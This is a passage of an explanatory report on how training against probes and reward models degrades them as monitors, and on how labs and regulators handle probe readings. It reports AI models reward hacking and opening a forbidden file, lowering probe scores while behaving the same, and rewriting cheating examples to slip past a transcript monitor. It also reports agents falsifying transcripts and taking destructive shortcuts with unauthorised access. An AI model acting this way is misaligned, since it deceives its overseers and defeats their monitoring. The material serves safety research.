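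Nobody in this example acted dishonestly or trained on the probe. Fel and colleagues note that developers already create this kind of pressure when they adjust rewards or training settings in response to cheating they observe. The calculation assumes that the relationship between score and reality stays the same however hard the developer selects, so more selection always brings some real improvement.

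### Over-optimised reward models

Experiments on reward models show what happens when the relationship changes. A reward model is a language model with an extra output that predicts how much people will like an answer. Developers use it to train other models. Like a probe, it reduces a network's activations to one number.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed a true standard they could consult thousands of times, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on its preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised answers against a proxy and recorded the scores the large model gave them. They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

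They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which expresses how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 2.05 for the best of 20. With d = √KL, the true reward R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method. In both formulas, α describes the early gains and β the later losses. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The proxy score kept rising after the true reward had begun to fall, so someone who watched only the proxy would have missed the peak.

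Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage. Optimising a larger model did not make the damage worse, at least between the two sizes they tried. They attributed the falling part of the curve mostly to extremal effects, and they expected no adversarial effects because their models were too weak.

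Later research has explained part of this pattern. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best achievable gain depends on the number M of comparisons used to train the proxy. Their theory gives

gain ∝ √min(log M, KL),

so optimisation beyond a KL of about log M brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. If this held exactly, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. In their experiments with the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variance in peak reward, but plain log M explained 99.0%, so those data barely separate the two. Growth in proportion to M fitted much worse, at 57.1%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimising against a reward model closely resembles picking the best of many random draws with the help of noisy comparisons, which is the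 situation of the developer with 20 candidates.

These curves support the general warning better than they support any particular number for probes. A separate reward model scores finished text, and its score for a given text never changes. A probe reads the network being trained, so training can change both the text and the probe's reading for a given text.

### Penalties and filters

A short calculation separates those two effects. Let τ be a text the model writes, π(τ) the probability of writing it, and s(τ) the probe's score for it. When the weights change, the average score changes according to

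∇E[s] = E[s(τ) ∇log π(τ)] + E[∇s(τ)].

The first term makes some texts more likely and others less likely. The second changes the score a given text receives. A developer who treats the score as an ordinary reward, with a fixed value for each text, uses only the first term.

Fel and colleagues compared the two approaches by training Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on an arithmetic puzzle in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target, and the exact number was in a file the model had been told not to read. A probe at layer 19 had learned to recognise the forbidden file access. The table gives results averaged over three training runs, with the probes' accuracy weighted so that 50% is chance. The original probe started at 98%.

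| Training | Opens the forbidden file | Original probe afterwards | New probe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Always | – | – |
| Score as a fixed penalty on reward | Almost never | 87–90% | 97–98% |
| Score as a penalty, with both terms | Almost never | 57% | 97–98% |

Both penalties stopped the cheating, and the model learned to solve nearly all the puzzles honestly. However, using both terms left the original probe almost useless as a monitor. In a second experiment, on harmful answers, the original probe's AUROC was 0.87 in a control without any penalty, 0.84 to 0.86 when the score served only as a reward, and 0.58 to 0.64 with both terms. In one longer run with both terms it fell to 0.30, so the probe usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. A new probe still reached at least 0.83.

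The kind of training matters as well as the formula. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that probes remained usable when they guided preference tuning, but partly failed when their score was a penalty in supervised fine-tuning. Using several probes at once helped only a little. Toxic language is easy to recognise in the output, so these results may not carry over to variables that only a probe can detect.

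Deleting flagged examples keeps the probe's score out of the loss, but it can still teach the model to cheat in ways the probe doesn't detect. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 episodes contain cheating and a probe catches 90% of those. The filter leaves 100 cheating episodes, all of which the probe missed, and the model may learn from them. Filtering can also fail to stop the cheating. When Fel and colleagues removed the episodes in which the model opened the forbidden file, the cheating stopped in only one of three runs.

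### Capability probes and misconduct probes

Most of this evidence concerns misconduct, such as cheating or harmful advice. The task reward may favour cheating while a penalty applies when cheating is detected. World-model probes instead track a state that the network needs for its task. A network that predicts Othello moves makes fewer errors if it represents the board, and its loss does not depend on whether a researcher can read that representation. Ordinary training therefore does not reward hiding it.

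Training a network to predict moves does not specifically reward making the state easy for a probe to read. Gupta and colleagues found that, on the small Rubik's Cube, average probe accuracy was only 0.39 after training on moves alone, but a modest amount of training to predict the colours raised it to 0.75. The networks also came to rely more on the represented cube, so training that pushes probe accuracy up can build a real representation. But this training used the correct colours as its target. A network trained to raise an existing probe's score could more easily do so without tracking the cube.

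Rewarding a low reading is more dangerous for the indicator. A developer might penalise high readings on a probe for skill at attacking networks, hoping to remove the skill, or a reporting rule might give developers a reason to want low scores. The argument from ordinary training then no longer applies. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* demonstrates that models trained against a probe can lower its score while behaving as before.

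This difference affects how much a developer loses by leaving probes out of training. A penalty on a misconduct probe may be the best available way to stop the misconduct, as it was in the arithmetic puzzle. A capability probe is meant to give warning, and the developer can reduce a capability in other ways, such as removing training data on the subject. It therefore seems reasonable to be stricter about keeping capability probes out of training.

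### What laboratories say they do

The most detailed public account from a frontier developer is Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. It uses "Goodharting" to mean overfitting to an evaluation, so that a good result no longer reflects how the model behaves in comparable situations. This can happen when developers train directly on an evaluation or repeatedly adjust the training process until the result improves.

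Anthropic's rule is not to train against monitors that read the model's activations or its chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before an answer. It lists two exceptions, both involving the chain of thought. First, some of the fine-tuning data came from earlier models' transcripts and had passed through filters that had access to the reasoning. Second, the reward code mistakenly had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. This error was confined to computer use, office tasks and a few science and engineering environments, but it had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much it changed the final model's reasoning.

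Monitoring results influence training indirectly, because staff act on what they find. Anthropic tries to limit the resulting pressure by keeping three sets of material apart, much as machine learning researchers separate training, validation and test data. Audits and monitoring act as the test set, and nobody trains against them or adjusts a fix until their results improve. When they reveal a problem, staff build a small separate evaluation that reproduces it and use that evaluation to compare possible fixes. The data for the fix come from a third source, which resembles neither the test set nor the evaluation.

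Early internal users of Mythos Preview saw it gain access it should not have had and take destructive shortcuts. Anthropic added training environments that penalise such behaviour, but designed them to differ from its evaluations and from the situations in which users had seen the problem, so any improvement there would have to come from generalisation. In a few cases, including one involving whistleblowing, Anthropic left the behaviour alone because it had not studied the cause thoroughly enough to justify a fix.

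One of Anthropic's tests shows why repeated adjustment matters. Its transcript monitor detected about 90% of realistic cheating examples. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite detected examples to make them less noticeable. After one attempt, the monitor still rated every example as a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically harsh because its training doesn't use the monitor's verdicts. But a team that changes its data 50 times while watching the same score is also searching with feedback, even if it isn't trying to fool anyone.

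Anthropic judges the overall risk of Goodharting to be low. Separating test, validation and training material is a sound design that would suit world-model probes well. However, the account relies on Anthropic's description of its own practice, and the 8% error shows that a measurement can leak into training without anyone deciding to use it.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has used probes both as monitors and as part of the reward. Its September 2026 study of reward hacking used them only as monitors. It found cheating in 50% to 96% of episodes across three open models and three benchmarks, and the probes caught some cases that a language model reading the chain of thought had missed. Goodfire proposes pausing a run when a probe detects cheating, or repairing the faulty tasks that encourage it, and says research into how these measures affect training is ongoing. In November, Fel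 and colleagues, also at Goodfire, published the experiments that put probe scores into the reward. They consider the results encouraging but leave open whether the findings will hold for frontier models and longer runs.

### Protecting the indicator

A developer can hold out some probes, so that nobody sees their readings until a decision is final. In the example with 20 candidates, a second probe of equal quality with independent errors would put the winner about 1.1 units below average, matching its real ability. If the two probes' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second would put it about 1.5 units below. Held-out probes need different labels and test passages, because probes that share these are likely to share errors. At two minutes per label, 2,000 new labels for each of 20 variables would take about 1,300 hours. Each decision based on a held-out probe's reading also makes that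 probe less independent, so the developer needs to use these probes sparingly or have replacements ready.

Keeping a probe secret protects it from selection, but training can still change the activations it reads. In the experiment on harmful answers, the penalty acted at layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 upwards. A frozen probe held in reserve at another of those layers would have failed too.

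**Fresh probes.** Training a new probe on the current checkpoint solves that problem, and it recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy in the arithmetic puzzle. It adds little computation if the passages and labels stay fixed. If a new linear probe also fails, Fel and colleagues suggest trying a nonlinear probe, then another layer, and finally a separate model that reads the text. Success with the separate model would not be evidence of what the trained network itself represents.

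Fresh probes are less reliable if they too become targets. Gao and colleagues calculated how much a developer would gain by periodically replacing the reward model during reinforcement learning. If k models each cover an equal share of the distance d, the final reward rises by βd log k. Each doubling of k therefore adds about 0.69βd but doubles the work of collecting new data. Replacement also doesn't reduce regressional errors, because optimisation can favour each new model's errors. The formula assumes that α and β stay constant, which Gao and colleagues had not tested.

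**Causal checks.** Editing the represented state can show whether the network uses the representation behind a high probe score. This is the best protection against a representation that exists only because training rewarded its readability. It helps less when the score is suspiciously low, because an edit along the old probe's direction may do nothing if the representation has moved. In the earlier worked example, running these checks at 20 checkpoints took about 0.5% of the training compute, and staff also have to interpret ambiguous results.

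Correcting for selection requires a log of every use of the indicator, because the correction depends on how many candidates the team compared, and nobody can reconstruct that number from the winning score. A useful log would record who saw each reading, what they were deciding, which alternatives they rejected and what they changed afterwards. Keeping it takes almost no computing, but it slows down routine work, and people will forget to record a casual glance at a dashboard. A log of human decisions would also have missed Anthropic's 8% error, because the reward code gained access to the reasoning without anyone choosing to give it. The log therefore has to include automatic records of every program that reads the scores.

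## When reporting rules reward a particular reading

A rule that attaches consequences to a threshold gives a developer a new reason to prefer one reading. A score just above the line may bring delay, expense or bad publicity that a score just below it would avoid. This is another case of Goodhart's law, except that the pressure can affect only how the developer analyzes and publishes the results, while the model stays the same.

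### What a crossing costs

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, shows how disruptive early evidence can be. It attributes a tightening of safeguards to the break-in at Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest model for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A competitor that had an equally capable model but hadn't run such a test would have had one less reason to pause.

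Some developers have the opposite incentive. A company that sells robots or scientific software may want to advertise that its model has a strong world model, and it can use the same probes as evidence. A company could use one analysis in its marketing and another in a filing to a regulator, so the two incentives don't cancel out.

No law yet attaches consequences to a probe score, so there is no record of a developer skewing one for a regulator. This is a concern because such scores change easily.

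### Choices that move a score

A developer can make each of the choices below without changing anything about training. The effects come from experiments described in earlier sections.

| Choice | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Variable | Linear probes on Othello-GPT scored 75.0% with black/white labels and 99.6% with mine/yours labels |
| Probe type | With the black/white labels, a nonlinear probe scored 98.7% |
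| Layer | At the end of Pythia-1.4B's pretraining, the best layer's probe was 0.317 more accurate than the final layer's |
| Test texts | Feng and colleagues recovered all the facts from 97% of template texts but only 26% of Spanish stories |
| Baseline | DINOv3's lead over an untrained copy shrank from 55 points to 22 when researchers tuned the untrained copy's probe |
| Checkpoint date | A probe on OLMo 3 32B scored 37.2% before training and 98.3% after the first 0.2% of pretraining |
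| Runs published | A proposed indicator for LunarLander correlated with performance at −0.71 in one run and up to +0.79 in others |

Suppose a law requires a report once a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.80 at identifying which machines an attacker controls. At one checkpoint, the developer tries combinations of three layers, two types of probe and two sets of test exercises.

| Probe and exercises | Layer 30 | Layer 50 | Layer 70 |
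|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, short | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Linear, long | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Nonlinear, short | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Nonlinear, long | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The developer could defend 0.77 by pointing out that a linear probe is less likely to compute the answer by itself, that long exercises resemble real attacks, and that staff used layer 30 for the previous model. It could defend 0.88 just as well by pointing out that a nonlinear probe finds patterns that no single direction captures, that short exercises have cleaner labels, and that layer 50 did best on separate data.

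Only 2 of the 12 readings fall below 0.80, so a developer who picked one analysis at random before seeing any results would avoid the report one time in six. A developer who looked at all 12 first could avoid it every time without falsifying a number. If the regulator saw all 12 readings, with their median of 0.825, the developer's choice of analysis would make no difference.

The choice also affects when a warning comes. If all twelve scores were rising by 0.01 a day, the highest would cross the threshold 11 days before the lowest, which is almost a quarter of a 47-day run.

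### What the rules require during training

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the clearest provision for evaluating a model before it is finished. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to full risk assessments before release and to "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. They set these points themselves, using measures such as time, training compute or stage of development. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. A working early-warning probe would help with that estimate.

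California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires less during training. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, and a report when they deploy a new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law doesn't require an evaluation at any particular checkpoint. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer who reported 0.77 in the example above would probably try to rely on that exception.

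Companies' own policies once set more definite intervals. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for more efficient methods), even during a training run, and every three months to cover fine-tuning. In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning.

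Checking probes at fixed multiples of compute leaves long gaps between checks late in a run. If a run uses compute at a steady rate for 47 days, with a check at each fourfold increase and the last check on the final day, the previous two checks fall on about day 3 and day 12. If a probe would have shown a warning sign on day 34, no one would see it until training was over.

Both companies have since moved away from fixed multiples. Google DeepMind's third framework, from September 2025, relies on regular early-warning evaluations, with alert thresholds meant to show that a model may reach a critical capability before the next round. Anthropic now publishes periodic reports on the risk from all its relevant models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, considers periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing one model when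 it is released. But a company can change its standard between reports. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous edition. Such a change may be justified, but anyone comparing two reports has to check whether a different result is due to the model or to the new threshold.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU code, does not specify when to assess risk during training. Risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development, but the evaluations with predetermined performance levels come before deployment. Staff then decide whether a model has crossed a threshold by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because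 it could not rule out that it had. This policy is cautious, but it can give staff a reason to avoid a measurement that might be ambiguous, since an ambiguous result could lead to the model being treated as over the threshold.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes more activity during training. It divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI assesses a model's monitorability during training and before release, and may stop training if the evidence falls short. For example, a model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two months earlier, goes further in principle. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before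 continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

None of these rules and policies sets a threshold for a probe score. The EU code comes closest, since it gives evaluation teams access to a model's activations where appropriate, but it lets them decide what to measure. Developers also read model internals on their own initiative. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by AI reviewers and people. These probes, like the features Anthropic monitored in training transcripts, are used to find misconduct rather than to track a growing capability.

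In late November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold. The first cutoff is still unspecified. Perplexity is easier to standardise than a probe score, but it too depends on the developer's choice of test text and how the model splits that text into tokens.

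### How outsiders have judged the evidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best available guide to how outsiders might treat probe results. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from the company's internal report. Their best guess was that catastrophic risk from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

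The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been overconfident in the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was accurate. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

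The reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The same doubt applies to a flat probe curve. Suppose that a capability has a 20% chance of arriving, and that the curve stays flat in 90% of runs in which it doesn't arrive and in 60% of runs in which it does. After a flat curve, the chance that the capability arrives is

0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 14%.

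The reading lowers the estimate only from 20% to 14%. A developer who reports a reassuring curve should also report how often the probe misses a capability, but nobody has that figure yet for a frontier model.

People can still dispute whether a model has crossed a threshold after an evaluator has seen confidential evidence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 case on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Replacing the judgement with a probe score would make the reading more precise,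 but people could still disagree about whether the probe measured the right thing.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, is cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (December 2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can work out, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether that matches their intentions. The primer warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops. The accompanying research paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), is more pessimistic. It reports that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. The evidence comes from tests before deployment, so it doesn't show when in training the weakening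 began.

### Registering the analysis in advance

Registration addresses the problem of the twelve readings. Before the run, the developer writes down the variable, labels, layers, probe type, test texts, baseline, checkpoint schedule and warning threshold, and gives the plan to someone who can later confirm that it hasn't changed.

Xun and Howe both worked this way. Xun had to report an indeterminate result, and Howe could not have produced the alarm's successes in blind tests by choosing its threshold after the tests.

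A developer can register a plan without revealing it by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the document. Changing one word of the plan would produce a different hash, so an auditor who later receives the plan can check that it is the original. The developer should add a long random number to the document first, since a competitor could otherwise guess likely plans and compare their hashes with the published one. A developer could still cheat by registering fifty plans and revealing only the most flattering one, so the register has to show how many plans each developer has filed for each run.

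Even with registration, a developer who fitted all twelve probes to last year's model already knows that linear probes with long exercises give low readings, and can register that analysis in good conscience. It would be safer to register all twelve analyses and a rule for combining them, such as taking the median, or to have an outsider pick one at random after the developer saves the checkpoint.

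A fixed plan can also commit a developer to a mistake, such as the black/white labels for Othello-GPT. Developers need to be free to add analyses during a run, as long as they mark them as additions and still report the registered ones.

### Outside probes and saved checkpoints

An outside evaluator with its own variables, labels and test passages can avoid much of this problem, because the developer can't choose an analysis it hasn't seen. The weights can stay with the developer if the evaluator brings the passages to the developer's machines, fits the probes there and takes away only the scores. However, the developer could keep a copy of the passages, and the evaluator would then need new ones with new labels.

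Checkpoints matter because questions often arise after the fact. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, James Henry (2026), a commentator who builds probes, makes this point about the July break-in. He recounts that investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. METR estimated that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry found no mention of activations in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one. With a saved copy of the weights, investigators could have run new tests on the model and read its activations, although no one has shown that probes would have explained what the agents did.

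Outsiders' access has grown since then. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. METR's first large assessment on these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's earlier review drew on much less information and appeared without redactions. Deeper access gives evaluators a better basis for their judgement, but the public has to take more of that judgement on trust.

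Redwood Research proposes independently verified reports on the "opaque serial depth" of both released models and internal prototypes. This is roughly the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without putting any of it into readable text. Evaluators could check the reports through employee interviews and a whistleblower channel, without seeing a model's architecture. This method suits facts about a model's design because many engineers know them. It would work less well for probe scores, since evaluators can learn from interviews who ran which analysis but can't reproduce the score that way.

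### Publishing null results

Successful warnings mean little unless the developer also reports the failures. Suppose a useless variable has a 5% chance of rising shortly before some new capability appears. Among 200 useless variables, about 10 will then seem to have predicted it, and a developer who publishes those 10 will appear to have an excellent monitoring system. The search for a warning sign in LunarLander shows that this danger is real, because its best candidate failed on new runs.

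A short table for each run would supply most of the missing information by showing how many variables the developer registered, how many gave a warning, how many of the capabilities arrived, and how many arrived without a warning. The table need not name the variables. Even so, a developer has little reason to publish it voluntarily, because failures make its monitoring look weak and successes raise questions about why the run continued. A regulator could collect the tables in confidence and publish combined figures for several developers, which would also start to build a record across runs that a single run can't provide.

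### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this secret. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. In the November assessment, it said its redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A probe curve plotted against dates and compute would show how long a run lasted and perhaps when the training data changed. Plotting it against the fraction of the run completed would hide some of that information.

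A list of successful precursors is even more sensitive. Gupta and colleagues found that training networks to predict the colours of a Rubik's Cube made them better at solving it. If a developer published which representation forms just before a model becomes good at research or cyberattacks, competitors would learn what to train for. This is a reason to share such lists with evaluators confidentially, but a weaker reason to withhold the number of warnings and misses.

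Saved checkpoints are a security risk because anyone who stole a late one would get most of the value of the finished model. A rule that required developers to keep every checkpoint, or to send copies to several evaluators, would give thieves more places to attack. Developers could reduce the risk by keeping perhaps 20 checkpoints and letting evaluators use them only on the company's own systems.

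The developers' best argument may be that probes are still an immature measure. No probe has a known false-alarm rate on frontier models, and the field's view of what makes a good probe can change within months, as it did for Othello. A law written between the 2022 and 2023 Othello papers could have required the wrong kind of probe for years. AISI is similarly cautious in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It warns that risks now emerge during development, but it isn't seeking to mandate requirements and hopes that shared practice can later inform formal standards.

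If the rules leave everything flexible, the company that bears the consequences chooses among the twelve readings. A law could instead regulate the procedure by requiring developers to register an analysis before each large run, keep a limited number of checkpoints, and give an evaluator every registered result, while leaving the choice of probe to current research. This would make selective reporting harder without fixing any particular measure. Someone with expertise in both probing and the capability concerned would still have to judge whether the registered analysis was sensible, and evaluators may have few people to do this (METR's team inside Anthropic has six).
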